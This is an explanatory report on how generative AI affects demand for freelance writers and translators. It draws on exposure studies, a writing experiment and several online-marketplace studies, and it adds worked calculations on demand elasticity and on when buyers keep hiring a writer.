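# Generative AI and the work of writers, translators and customer support agents: which tasks it takes over and what work remains

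## Text work as a set of tasks, and when a tool becomes a competitor

Generative models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems that produce new text from an instruction. They affect people who earn a living from text or conversation, including freelance writers, translators, ghostwriters and customer support agents, in two ways. A writer who uses a model can finish a text sooner, and then take on more work or charge less for each piece. A client can use the same model directly and may no longer need the writer. Economists call it substitution when a buyer uses the model instead of paying a person, and complementarity when the model makes the person's remaining tasks more valuable, so that demand for the person holds or rises. Which effect is larger depends only partly on how well the model writes.

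### The tasks in a commissioned text

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a collection of separable tasks. Suppose a company that installs heat pumps orders a 900-word article for its customers. The writer first finds out who will read the article, what the company wants from it and what the company forgot to mention. The writer then researches the subject, perhaps by calling an installer, drafts the text, edits it for length and tone, and checks the figures and names. The writer also deals with the client, who may want another paragraph or change their mind. If the article gives the wrong subsidy amount and a customer complains, someone has to take responsibility for the error.

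A model cuts drafting from hours to minutes. It also speeds up most editing and the part of research that involves reading published material. It can speed up checking by quickly comparing a draft with a source document, but it can also add to the checker's work, because a draft written by a model may contain invented facts that a careful human draft would not. Taking the brief and dealing with the client depend on what the client knows and has not written down, which a model lacks unless someone types it in. Answering for errors hardly gets faster, because for this task the client is paying for a person or firm to hold responsible.

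### What exposure scores measure

Researchers use "exposure" to mean the degree to which a model can do a task or greatly speed it up. The best-known ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in 2024. The paper uses O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that breaks about a thousand occupations into some 19,000 tasks. Human raters, and separately GPT-4, labeled a task as directly exposed if ChatGPT could at least halve the time a person needs for it with no loss of quality. They used another label for tasks where the same saving would require extra software built on top of the model.

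The human raters judged on average about 15% of tasks directly exposed, but 76.5% for interpreters and translators, the highest share of any occupation. When Eloundou and colleagues also counted software-dependent tasks at half weight, the figure was 82.5% for writers and authors and 82.4% for translators.

These figures are judgments made in early 2023, not measurements of how long translators take to do their work. The raters knew language models well but were less familiar with most of the occupations. GPT-4, using a similar rubric, did not place translators among its five most exposed occupations. The raters also judged direct exposure with GPT-3.5-generation models in mind, which were far weaker than today's.

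Microsoft's researchers replaced the judgments with records of use. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, analysed 200,000 American conversations with the chatbot Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. A model sorted each conversation into the 332 broader work activities that O\*NET also lists, once for what the user was trying to do and once for what the chatbot did. From this they computed an applicability score for each occupation:

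score = sum over the occupation's activities of (importance × use × completion × scope)

Importance is the weight of the activity in the occupation. Use is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot activity and 0 otherwise. Completion is the share of conversations in which the chatbot finished the user's task, and scope is the share in which it showed it could handle at least a moderate part of that kind of work. The published figure is the average of the figures for the user's side and the chatbot's side.

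Translators again came first, at 0.492, followed by historians at 0.462, writers and authors at 0.454, customer service representatives at 0.408 and editors at 0.367. The translators' score is roughly the product of three figures. About 98% of their work, weighted by importance, falls under activities for which people use Copilot, and for those activities the completion rate is 88% and the scope share 57%. So 0.492 does not mean that a model does half of a translator's work. The level of the scores depends heavily on the 0.05% cut-off, and Tomlinson and colleagues recommend using them only to compare occupations. Even the ranking is odd in places. Passenger attendants score slightly above technical writers and proofreaders, presumably because giving information to customers counts as the same activity whether it happens on a train or in a chat window.

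The two measures agree fairly well (the correlation across occupations, weighted by employment, is 0.73), and people misread both as forecasts of job loss. Imas notes in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that people who hear that a job is "80% exposed" picture 80% of it disappearing. But the definition of exposure used by Eloundou and colleagues doesn't distinguish between helping workers and displacing them. Tomlinson and colleagues write that it "would be a mistake" to infer job or wage losses from their scores. They give the example of cash machines, which took over a core task of bank tellers. The number of tellers still went up, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them.

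The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which now uses the Microsoft scores as one input to its official exposure categories, is just as cautious. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* calls any employment effects "highly uncertain", and according to TechInformed the bureau warns that the categories do not separate automation from augmentation or forecast employment or wages. *AI and jobs*, a review of the field by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), objects that such metrics capture whether automation is feasible but omit the economic, legal and social factors that decide whether anyone adopts it. The case of translators also counts against reading the scores as a forecast. The economist Luis Garicano told Yascha Mounk that the number of translators had not dropped, although a head count does not show whether their fees have changed.

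### An experiment with 40% less time

Exposure ratings assume a time saving. *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) measured one in an early experiment with 444 college-educated marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff and managers. Each participant did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email, with bonus payments for good work. Between the tasks, Noy and Zhang had a random half sign up for ChatGPT and told them they could use it on the second. The other half signed up for Overleaf, a text editor that was of no particular help. Three experienced people from the writer's occupation graded each text without knowing which tool the writer had used.

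On the second task, the control group averaged 27 minutes and a grade of 3.8 on a seven-point scale, while the ChatGPT group averaged 17 minutes and a grade of 4.5. *Science* later published a version with 453 participants. Its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023), gives the usually cited figures of 40% less time and 18% higher quality. Weak writers gained most. In the control group, people who got good grades on the first task tended to get good grades on the second (a correlation of 0.49), and access to ChatGPT halved that correlation.

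Without the model, participants spent about a quarter of their time brainstorming, half writing a rough draft and a quarter editing. With it, the share spent drafting fell by more than half and the share spent editing more than doubled. Given the average total times, that means drafting fell from about 13 minutes to 4 at most, while editing rose from about 7 minutes to 8 or 9, even though the whole job was much shorter.

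It is not clear how much editing this was, because the shares are self-reported. Noy and Zhang also took a snapshot of each text every minute and found that people were active for only three minutes on average after a large block of text appeared. In the ChatGPT group, 68% said they had submitted the model's first output unchanged. Those who worked on it longer did not get better grades, and the group as a whole scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output that the graders also saw. Noy and Zhang concluded that the model was mostly replacing participants' effort and adding little to their skills. This is worse for freelancers than the headline result suggests, because if a writer adds nothing that a grader can detect, the client could have pasted in the text without them.

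However, the tasks were short, and the instructions contained everything participants needed to know. Two weeks later, most participants who were not using ChatGPT in their jobs said it lacked context, because their writing depended on particular customers, real-time information or their own company's products. In MIT Economics' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*, Noy expected the gain to be smaller outside the laboratory because fact-checking and prompting take time. The studies that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed are consistent with this, with productivity gains of about 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments. More than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. All these findings concern models that are now two or three generations old. Newer models draft better and can read a company's files, which supplies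 some of the missing context, so the 40% is best treated as a historical benchmark and a convenient number for calculations.

### How many more texts would buyers have to order?

If the 40% time saving is accurate, a writer who needed ten hours for ten texts now needs six. If fees fall in proportion to the hours, each text costs 60% of its old price. The writer's total stays at ten hours only if buyers order 16.7 texts (10 ÷ 0.6), or 67% more than before.

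At that point buyers spend as much as before, since 16.7 texts at 0.6 of the old price cost the same as 10 texts did. This corresponds to a demand elasticity of 1, where elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. The quantity rises by 67% rather than 40% because the effects of small price cuts compound over a 40% fall. If the elasticity, ε, stays constant throughout the fall, hours after the change are 0.6^(1−ε) times hours before.

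| Elasticity of demand | Texts ordered (100 before) | Hours of work (100 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 129 | 77 |
| 1 | 167 | 100 |
| 2 | 278 | 167 |

Each end of the table is plausible for some kinds of text. A dentist needs one page about the practice, whatever the price. A shop that has descriptions for only a tenth of its 20,000 products might order the rest once they are cheap enough. Imas makes the same point with a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker learns to make ten a day and customers still want only ten in total, nine workers lose their jobs, but if the elasticity is above 1, the firm hires more workers.

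Fees might also fall by less than hours do. A writer who keeps the old fee earns the same money in 60% of the time, though probably not for long once competing writers have the same tool. The calculation's weaker assumption is that every extra order goes to a writer. A buyer who wants 67% more text can now also get it directly from the tool.

### When the buyer keeps the writer

Buyers of text do use AI tools to write it. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report from OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, puts content writing at 14.5% of sampled ChatGPT conversations and 1.3% of Upwork job posts. It also cites an earlier OpenAI finding that, among work messages tied to a specific occupation, 43.5% concern a task that belongs to an occupation other than the user's own, as when the heat pump installer drafts an article. The ChatGPT and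 Upwork data do not track the same clients, so they cannot show that a conversation replaced an order, though freelance demand for such writing has fallen over the same years.

The buyer's decision comes down to one comparison. Let F be the writer's fee, T the cost of the buyer's own time when working with a model, p the added chance of a serious error compared with hiring the writer, and L the loss if that error happens. The buyer keeps the writer when

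F < T + p × L

Suppose a writer charges $150, the buyer's own time on the job is worth $30, and working without the writer raises the chance of a mistake by 2 percentage points. If a mistake would cost $500, doing the job alone costs the buyer $30 + 0.02 × $500 = $40, so the buyer does it alone. If a mistake would cost $10,000, doing it alone costs $30 + 0.02 × $10,000 = $230, so the buyer hires the writer. The two options cost the same when a mistake would cost $6,000.

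The writer and the model's maker can each change the break-even loss. If the writer passes the whole 40% time saving on to the client, the fee falls to $90 and the break-even loss to $3,000, so more jobs are worth giving to a person. At the old fee, a better model that halves the added risk to 1% raises the break-even loss to $12,000, and the buyer does the $10,000 job without the writer, at an expected cost of $130. Better models therefore help the writer by lowering F and hurt the writer by lowering p and T, and the formula alone isn't enough to tell which effect will be larger.

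The formula is rough because it treats the two texts as equally good apart from errors and assumes that buyers know p. Many don't. A buyer who reads no Portuguese cannot tell a sound Portuguese translation from a bad one, and may underrate the risk until a customer complains, or overrate it and keep paying for a person. T also has to include the cost of the buyer's own checking, which can exceed $30 if the buyer is slow at it.

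### Weak and strong bundles

Instead of hiring someone for the whole job or doing it themselves, buyers can have a model write the draft and pay a person for the rest. Translation agencies do this when they pay translators to correct machine output. Whether this makes sense depends on how easily the job's tasks can be separated. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) starts from the observation that labour markets price jobs, not tasks. A job is a task bundle, meaning a set of tasks that the client or employer buys together from one person. In the paper's model, a job has two tasks. AI can assist with one of them while the person still sells the whole service, or it can do that task by itself and leave the person the other.

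If splitting the job costs little, the bundle is weak. AI takes over part of the work and the human job narrows. If demand for the product is also inelastic enough, the occupation loses work in the way the table above describes. In a strong bundle, where splitting costs a lot, the human gets better at the job with AI and keeps the larger share of what the customer pays.

In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, an essay for general readers, Garicano gives three reasons a bundle of tasks is hard to split. First, nobody can tell in advance which tasks a customer will need. A support call about a small bug can turn into a complicated account problem, and passing the caller back and forth between machine and human is expensive. Second, some tasks help with others. The writer who interviewed the installer drafts a better article than someone who was given the transcript, because the interview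 also showed what mattered. Third, when a model drafts a text, a human signs it and it turns out to be wrong, it is hard to separate their contributions, so clients and courts want one person to blame. This third reason corresponds to the task of answering for errors in the heat pump article, and much of that task's value is the L in the buyer's formula.

Garicano's main example of a weak bundle is the travel agent. Booking was easy to separate from the rest of the job and move online, and US employment of travel agents is now more than 60% below its peak around 2000. The agents who stayed moved to planning elaborate trips, and weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Writers could also end up fewer in number and better paid, which would look like a success if a study measured only the pay of those who remained.

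Coy, in *May Your Job Be Messy*, puts writers in the bottom tier of jobs, where AI can already work alone. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, summarising a talk by Garicano, describes that tier as jobs made of clean, verifiable tasks, where the price of the task collapses unless demand, regulation or a taste for human work protects it. The bottom tier seems right for product descriptions, where the brief is a specification sheet and nobody needs the writer afterwards, but wrong for a chief executive's memoir. The job title "writer" covers both kinds of work, so an exposure score for writers averages over them.

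Imas is more hopeful about jobs with many tasks, and relies on a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which the value of the output is the product of the quality of every task. A worker divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the hours spent on it. If a machine takes over one of seven tasks, the worker can spend 7/6 as much time on each of the other six. That multiplies output by (7/6)^6, or about 2.5, so output rises even if the machine does its task only 40% as well as the worker did. Imas calls this the focus effect. Its size depends heavily on the assumption that quality rises in proportion to hours, but a 70-minute client call is rarely a sixth better than a 60-minute one. The effect also doesn't last, because each automated task gives the employer more to gain from automating the next, since automating the last one removes the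 whole wage.

Generative AI can help some workers in an occupation and harm others. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) use a model in which workers have different skills. In exposed office jobs, those who specialise in processing information lose, while those who are good at dealing with clients gain as the job shifts towards client work. AI may therefore hurt a writer whose main strength is drafting quickly but help a colleague with the same job title who is good at working out what a confused client wants.

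### Separating the model's effect from everything else

Theory doesn't settle whether generative AI helps or hurts text workers, so the answer has to come from data on orders, pay and hiring. A simple before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of AI, because freelance earnings also change with interest rates, advertising budgets and the end of the pandemic boom. Many studies of text work therefore use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar, less affected group over the same period.

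In an invented example, freelance writers on a platform earned $2,000 a month before a model's release and $1,700 after it, a fall of $300. Video editors on the same platform, whose work the model could not do, went from $2,400 to $2,300, a fall of $100. The editors' $100 fall serves as an estimate of the change that affected everyone, so the model's estimated effect on writers is −$300 − (−$100) = −$200 a month.

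The main assumption, which economists call parallel trends, is that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the model. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers check whether the groups moved together in the months before the release. A good match supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. The assumption also depends on whether the change is measured in dollars or percentages. If writers would have lost the same percentage as video editors, rather than the same dollar amount, the general decline accounts for $83 of their loss and the estimated effect becomes −$217.

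The estimate can also be wrong if the model affects the comparison group. If writers who lose clients retrain as video editors and push down earnings there, the method understates the effect on writers. It overstates the effect if clients spend what they save on articles on more video, which raises video editors' earnings.

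## Freelance writing jobs on online marketplaces

Much of what economists know about how generative models affect text workers' income comes from online marketplaces such as Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com, where clients hire freelancers for remote work. A client posts a job with a description, a list of skills and a budget. Freelancers apply and name a price, and the client picks one or none of them. Many jobs end within weeks, so a client who no longer needs a writer can stop posting jobs without dismissing anyone.

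Ordinary employers react more slowly than marketplace clients. *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a Brookings article by economists who also wrote one of the marketplace studies, explains that employment contracts are rigid and usually cover a mixture of tasks, such as answering email, going to meetings and dealing with clients. A model that can do some of these doesn't yet replace the employee. Marketplaces are also easier to study because researchers can download dated postings and freelancers' job histories, whereas nobody keeps a list of the articles that companies used to order by email and no longer do.

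The features that make marketplaces quick to react also make them unlike ordinary employment. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, studies of online labour markets find that demand for writing and translation fell by 20–50%, while the effects on ordinary employment in Denmark were smaller than 1%. The marketplace results below are therefore a poor guide to what happens to staff writers, at least in the short run.

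### Fewer jobs and lower earnings per writer

In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) followed freelancers on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the data cover its first five months. Using difference-in-differences, they compared people who offered writing, proofreading or copy-editing with people in less affected occupations. The writers' number of jobs per month fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%, relative to the comparison group.

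Hui, Reshef and Zhou separately analyzed designers and illustrators after the release of two image generators, DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and Midjourney that July. The results were almost the same as for writers, with 2.1% fewer jobs and 5.2% lower earnings. The earlier version of the paper (2023) reports a sample of 92,547 freelancers, and the later one reports 79,322 for the text analysis, but the main estimates for writers are identical in both versions and rest on the same 1,236,052 monthly observations.

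The 2% figure is probably too low, at least if read as an ordinary percentage. Hui and colleagues also split the effect into two parts. The chance that a writer started any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, and writers who did find work got 4.7% fewer jobs. Across the sample, 18% of freelancers start a job in an average month, so 1.2 points is a fall of about 7% (the paper puts it at about 10%). If 7% fewer writers find work and those who do get 4.7% fewer jobs, the total number of jobs falls by roughly 11% (0.93 × 0.953 ≈ 0.89).

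The discrepancy arises because most freelancers start no new job in most months. Economists usually measure percentage changes with logarithms, but zero has no logarithm, so Hui and colleagues used the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers and also works for zero. Near zero, however, it behaves more like the number itself, so a fall of 0.02 means about 0.02 fewer jobs a month. The average freelancer starts only 0.35 jobs a month, so this is a drop of about 6%.

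The estimated effect on earnings would have been about twice as large if the study had measured earnings in cents instead of dollars, because the change raises the transformed value of every month with earnings by 4.6 and leaves months without earnings at zero. If the calculation leaves out freelancers' past earnings, past jobs and ratings, the estimate shrinks to 3.5% and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. So the study is decent evidence that writers lost work, but weaker evidence of how much money they lost.

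The researchers collected profiles only once, in April 2023, so the sample also leaves out writers who had given up and closed their accounts by then, which probably makes the losses look smaller. Nor could the researchers see what people earned elsewhere. Average earnings on Upwork were only $181 a month, so the platform can't have been the main source of income for most of the sample.

### Fewer postings, especially for short jobs

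Counting job postings avoids the problem of writers who leave the marketplace. In *Who is AI replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) studied postings on a large marketplace that they don't name. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, postings for "automation-prone" work (writing, engineering, and software, app and web development) fell by 21% relative to postings for "manual-intensive" work (data entry, audio services and video services). The 21% covers the whole automation-prone group, which is mostly programming, so it doesn't show how much postings for writing alone fell.

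The working paper, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), covers about 1.4 million postings from July 2021 to July 2023 and reports that writing postings fell by 30%, software and web development postings by 21% and engineering postings by 10%. The 30% is the fall in writing relative to three kinds of comparison work. According to a table of averages in the paper, writing postings in a typical country and week fell by about 39% after ChatGPT's release, while postings for the comparison work fell by about 12% on average. That left writing at 61% of its earlier level and the comparison work at 88%, and 0.61 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 0.70, a relative fall of 30%.

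Data entry is questionable in the comparison group, since a language model can also do some of it. It fell by about 21%, compared with about 7% each for audio and video. If ChatGPT caused part of the fall in data entry, the study understates the effect on writing. Writing fell by about 34% relative to audio and video alone, based on the same averages.

Whichever of these figures is right, a drop in postings doesn't mean an equal drop in paid jobs. On this marketplace as few as a quarter of postings end with the client hiring someone, so some of the lost postings wouldn't have led to a hire anyway. The lost jobs may also be the small ones. Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining automation-prone jobs were more complex and paid better, although more freelancers competed for each of them. If clients post six jobs at $50 and four at $400, and half of the $50 jobs then disappear, postings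 fall by 30% but total spending falls by only 8%. The average budget rises from $190 to $250, even though none of the remaining jobs pays more than before.

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, looked more closely at which jobs disappeared. They sorted more than three million postings from another unnamed marketplace, which may be the same one, into 116 groups by the skills clients asked for. They labelled each group partly by hand and partly with GPT-4o. A group was substitutable if a non-expert with a language model could do the work about as well without an expert's help. It was complementary if the work still needed an expert but a model could at least halve the expert's time. In the remaining groups, models were of limited help. The researchers tried to judge what models could do in November 2022, but they did the labelling in 2024, after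 other studies had reported the fall in writing work, so hindsight may have influenced some labels.

Only 12 groups were substitutable, nearly all of them writing or translation. After ChatGPT's release, postings in these groups fell by 24% relative to the unaffected groups. Postings in the unaffected groups rose by 17% over the period, so the absolute fall in the substitutable groups was about 11% (0.76 × 1.17 ≈ 0.89). The paper reports a fall of 7% because it adds −24% and +17%, although these percentages have different bases.

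The fall was steepest, at 25%, for jobs that clients expected to last three weeks or less. The estimated falls were 13% for jobs of three to nine weeks, 11% for nine to 18 weeks and 6% for longer jobs, but none of these three is statistically distinguishable from zero. The fall varied even more by kind of writing. Postings for "about us" pages fell by 59% and for property descriptions and other real estate writing by 52%, while blog writing, the largest of the affected groups, fell by 20%. Fiction, editing and scripts for explainer videos showed no significant fall. Teutloff and colleagues warn against reading too much into individual groups, because with so many groups, some will show large changes by chance.

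Still, the pattern makes sense from the client's side. The owner of a small company knows what should be on its "about us" page, can produce a draft with ChatGPT in minutes and will notice if the founding year is wrong. The client of a long project has to check much more and often lacks the knowledge to do it. So demand could fall soon after ChatGPT's release, even though it regularly invented facts, because clients could use it for the easy projects and go on posting the rest.

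### How 2% and 30% fit together

A 2% fall and a 30% fall look incompatible, but the studies measured different things.

| Study | What it counts | Comparison group | Data end | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Jobs started per writer per month | Less affected occupations on Upwork | April 2023 | −2% as published, about −11% recalculated |
| Demirci and colleagues | New writing postings | Data entry, audio and video | July 2023 | −30% |
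| Teutloff and colleagues | New postings for writing, translation and similar work | 45 groups of work little affected by language models | August 2023 | −24% |

Part of the gap disappears once the 2% is converted into an ordinary percentage. Part of the rest comes from what is counted. Hui and colleagues count jobs won by people with a live profile, and if some writers give up, the remaining work is shared among fewer people. Postings include jobs that nobody would have been hired for, and they may have fallen faster than hires if clients first stopped posting the jobs they were least sure about.

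The estimated loss also depends on which workers the writers are compared with. Hui and colleagues compare Upwork's writers with a group that includes programmers, but Demirci and colleagues count programmers among the affected workers and found that software postings fell by about a fifth. Comparing writers with people who are also losing work makes the writers' loss look smaller. Hui and colleagues therefore call their estimates a lower bound, to the extent that ChatGPT also affected the comparison occupations.

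Finally, the Upwork data end three months earlier than those of Demirci and colleagues, and the monthly estimates show the losses growing over time. Five months after ChatGPT's release, many clients had presumably tried it once or twice and hadn't yet changed how they ordered text. Nobody has run all the methods on one set of data, so it's unknown how much each difference contributes. But jobs per writer could easily have fallen by roughly a tenth by spring and postings by a quarter to a third by summer in the same market.

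### Could something else have caused the fall?

Freelance marketplaces grew quickly during the pandemic, and some decline afterwards was likely with or without ChatGPT. Consistent with this, Demirci and colleagues found that postings fell in every category they compared. But their comparison between groups removes any decline that the groups share. On the marketplace that Teutloff and colleagues studied, demand for writing fell even though demand for unaffected work was growing, so the fall was not part of a general decline.

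Writing may have grown more than other work during the pandemic and so had further to fall. If so, its decline should have begun before December 2022. Teutloff and colleagues tested this by using only data from before ChatGPT's release and treating 30 May 2022 as the release date. They found no effect. In the Upwork data, trends for writers and other freelancers were also roughly parallel before the release. To account for seasonal swings, Hui and colleagues compared writers with themselves in the same calendar months a year earlier. The losses remained and were often larger.

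Increased competition among freelancers doesn't seem to explain the lost work. An influx of people offering articles written with ChatGPT could have taken jobs from established writers even if demand hadn't changed, but Teutloff and colleagues find no increase in the total number of applications. The number of applicants per substitutable posting rose by about 22%, which they show was due to the fall in postings. Clients' average stated budget fell by about 12%, which isn't statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real cut. They also report that *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found no evidence of lower project values in similar data.

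A cut in marketing budgets in early 2023 is harder to rule out, because it would hurt copywriters more than data entry workers. But it should also have reduced orders for explainer video scripts, which are a form of marketing, and those orders held up fairly well. Demirci and colleagues also found that postings fell more in categories that people often searched for on Google together with ChatGPT, as in "ChatGPT writing". An increase of one standard deviation in such searches was associated with 8% fewer postings. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT caused the decline, since search interest follows the news and is a poor guide to what clients do afterwards.

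The marketplaces may also have changed their prices or advertising in ways that affected writing more than other work. Teutloff and colleagues say they can't test this, but they note that visits to the site stayed about the same around the release. Together, the tests make it likely that ChatGPT caused most of the relative fall in 2023. They are weaker evidence about later years, because other things had more time to change after the release.

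### A good record offered little protection

The Upwork study reports only "suggestive evidence" that top performers suffered most, and that evidence is thin for writers. The study's press release, INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), states the claim more firmly.

The large differences belong to image work. In the 2023 version, designers and illustrators with above-median past earnings lost an additional 7% of their jobs and 14% of their income. For writers with above-median past earnings, the additional losses were 1.2% of jobs and 2.9% of income, and the income figure could well be chance. The later version measures past earnings continuously. By its estimates, a writer who had earned twice as much as another lost about 0.35% more in jobs and 1.2% more in income. (The text of the paper attributes additional losses of 0.5% and 1.7% to a mere 1% difference in past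 earnings, which overstates the coefficients a hundredfold.)

Writers with Upwork's "Top Rated" badge lost an estimated additional 8.7% of their income. However, Hui and colleagues could see only who had the badge in April 2023, after the losses they were trying to explain. Successful freelancers might also lose more simply because those who rarely win jobs have almost no income to lose.

Clients' stated preferences fit the more cautious reading. In Teutloff and colleagues' data, substitutable postings fell by 17% where clients would accept a novice and by 26% where they wanted a veteran, but the difference is within the margin of error. So experience did not protect writers, and it may or may not have made things worse. Hui and colleagues suggest that the best freelancers charged more and didn't cut their prices much when a cheap alternative appeared. Weaker writers may also have gained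 more from using the model themselves, as Noy and Zhang's experiment would predict.

### The market three years later

The data in all these studies end in 2023. The November 2026 report by Chin and colleagues extends the Upwork data to June 2026, though with simpler methods. Three of its six authors work for OpenAI and three for Upwork. OpenAI sells the product that clients might use instead of a freelancer, and Upwork earns its money from clients and freelancers, so both companies have an interest in saying that AI creates larger projects for people. The report's figures on writing go against that interest, which makes them more credible.

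Chin and colleagues had a model classify about 37,000 conversations from consumer ChatGPT accounts between January 2025 and June 2026, leaving out schoolwork. Content writing (blogs, articles and scripts) accounted for 14.5% of the conversations, and professional and business writing, such as grant applications, reports and CVs, for another 10.2%. Professional and business writing made up only 0.4% of Upwork's postings in the first half of 2026. Many of the conversations were personal, and most would never have become a paid order.

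The change over time is more informative, but a falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer postings. If a marketplace grows from 1,000 postings to 2,000 while writing grows from 50 to 80, writing's share falls from 5% to 4% even though writers have 60% more postings to choose from. Most of the report's figures are shares, but Chin and colleagues also found that the number of content-writing postings fell more than twice as fast as postings on Upwork overall between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025. Over the following year, content writing's share fell from about 1.8% to 1.3%, a drop of almost a third, but there is no figure for the number of postings.

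To see whether the same thing happened elsewhere, the report compares 63 categories of work. A category counts as AI-intensive if its share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 was higher than its share of Upwork postings in early 2023. If people are using AI instead of hiring freelancers, AI-intensive categories should lose share on Upwork and the others should gain it.

| | Lost share on Upwork | Gained share on Upwork |
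|---|---|---|
| More common in ChatGPT | Fits substitution | 6 categories, does not fit |
| Less common in ChatGPT | 14 categories, does not fit | Fits substitution |

Of the 63 categories, 43 fit the pattern and 20 don't. The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. A category whose share happened to be unusually small in early 2023 would look AI-intensive for that reason alone, but its share would then tend to recover, which is the opposite of what substitution predicts.

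But the test gives small and large categories equal weight, and consumer ChatGPT use is an imperfect measure of what AI can replace. Web development makes up only 0.5% of the conversations, yet its share of Upwork postings fell by 2 percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, more than any other category's. Clients and programmers probably use other AI tools for this work. Chin and colleagues rightly state that their comparison does not show that ChatGPT use caused the changes on Upwork. For writing, however, the comparison agrees with earlier studies, which had better methods for isolating the cause.

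### Larger projects, mostly for other people

The report also examines "AI-related" postings, meaning those that ask for AI skills, require AI tools or involve improving something AI has produced. Their fixed budgets are 52% higher than those of other postings in the same category and month. Hourly postings offer rates only 1.5% higher, but the freelancers hired work 41% more hours in the first 90 days, which makes these contracts worth about 43% more over that period (1.41 × 1.015 ≈ 1.43). The higher fixed budgets therefore probably reflect bigger projects, with hardly any increase in hourly pay.

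AI-related projects may not need a writer. The largest kind of AI-related task in 2025 was building chatbots and machine-learning models, at 17.8% of the total. Video production, social media campaigns and marketing automation gained share between 2023 and 2025. AI-generated written content lost share, though the number of such jobs may still have grown. The projects also combine tasks that clients used to buy separately. Among AI-related postings with at least two tasks, an average of 8.4% of the task pairs were rare before generative AI, compared with 2.4% in other postings. Writers who can also edit video and run the campaign have a chance at this work, but clients may now see the text alone as a small part of the job.

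Some freelancers move into other kinds of work. Yiu, Seamans, Raj and Liu studied these moves in *Worker repositioning and technological change* (2026). According to the summary by Chin and colleagues, people in more exposed kinds of work shifted away from their old field and bid on more valuable contracts, though what they knew about the old field limited how far they could move. A copywriter can plausibly bid on a content strategy project, but moving into app development would take much longer, and software postings were falling as well. Hui and colleagues may have understated writers' losses in 2023 because of such moves.

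## Articles and marketing copy written for search engines

A great deal of copywriting work comes from website owners who want more visitors from Google, according to Germain's 2024 BBC article *AI took their jobs*. Some owners show visitors advertisements, and others hope to sell them something. Articles and pages written mainly to rank in search results are usually called search-optimised content. Because the buyer is paying for visits, generative models can hurt the writer in two ways. A model can write the article instead of a person. A search engine can also use a model to answer the reader's question above the search results, so fewer people visit the article, whoever wrote it.

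### From keyword to published page

Suppose the heat pump company from the earlier example wants people to find it on Google. Someone in marketing starts with a keyword tool, which estimates how many people search for a phrase each month and how hard it would be to outrank the current results. "Heat pump" is too competitive for a small company, but "heat pump running costs old house" might work. The marketer then writes a brief of about a page, with the phrase, a working title, a word count, related questions that people type into Google and the product to mention. The writer or an editor turns this into an outline, often after looking at the headings of the top-ranking pages.

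The writer then drafts the article, putting the phrase in the title and near the top, and adds links to the company's other pages and to outside sources. An editor checks the text, and someone publishes it with a short description for the search results page. A few months later the company checks whether the article ranks and may order a revision. Google treats some ways of raising a page's ranking as spam, such as repeating a phrase until the text sounds unnatural or buying links.

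This process suits a model well. The brief states most of what the client wants before drafting starts, whereas participants in Noy and Zhang's experiment complained that ChatGPT lacked the context of their jobs. The articles hardly vary in form, and the web text that models learn from is full of examples. The writer of a cheap article usually doesn't interview anyone, and if the job is to rearrange what the top ten search results already contain, a model can do it. The installer's records of what customers in old houses pay for electricity would add something new, but somebody has to get them from the installer first.

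### A team of more than 60 shrinks to one editor

Germain describes a writer, under the pseudonym Benjamin Miller, who in early 2023 led more than 60 writers and editors. They produced blog posts and articles to promote a company that resells data on everything from real estate to used cars. Then Miller's manager told him the company wanted to use AI to cut costs, and a month later it introduced an automated system. The manager typed a headline into an online form, a model generated an outline, and the writers wrote articles based on it. Miller still did the final edit.

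Within a few months the company had ChatGPT write the articles in full and fired most of the team. The few who stayed edited the drafts to make them sound more human. By 2024 Miller was doing this alone. He told Germain that the drafts needed more editing than his writers' work had, but that the edits were always the same kinds, such as cutting stiff or over-enthusiastic language. The company laid him off too, on 5 April 2024.

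This job was what Garicano and his co-authors call a weak bundle. The outline was easy to split off because a writer can work from someone else's, and once the writers were filling in standard outlines, the draft was easy to split off too. Editing kept Miller employed for some months, but only as long as the company thought his corrections were worth his salary. Miller says that by the time he left, nobody was reading the articles. If so, a mistake in one cost the company almost nothing, so L in the buyer's formula was close to zero.

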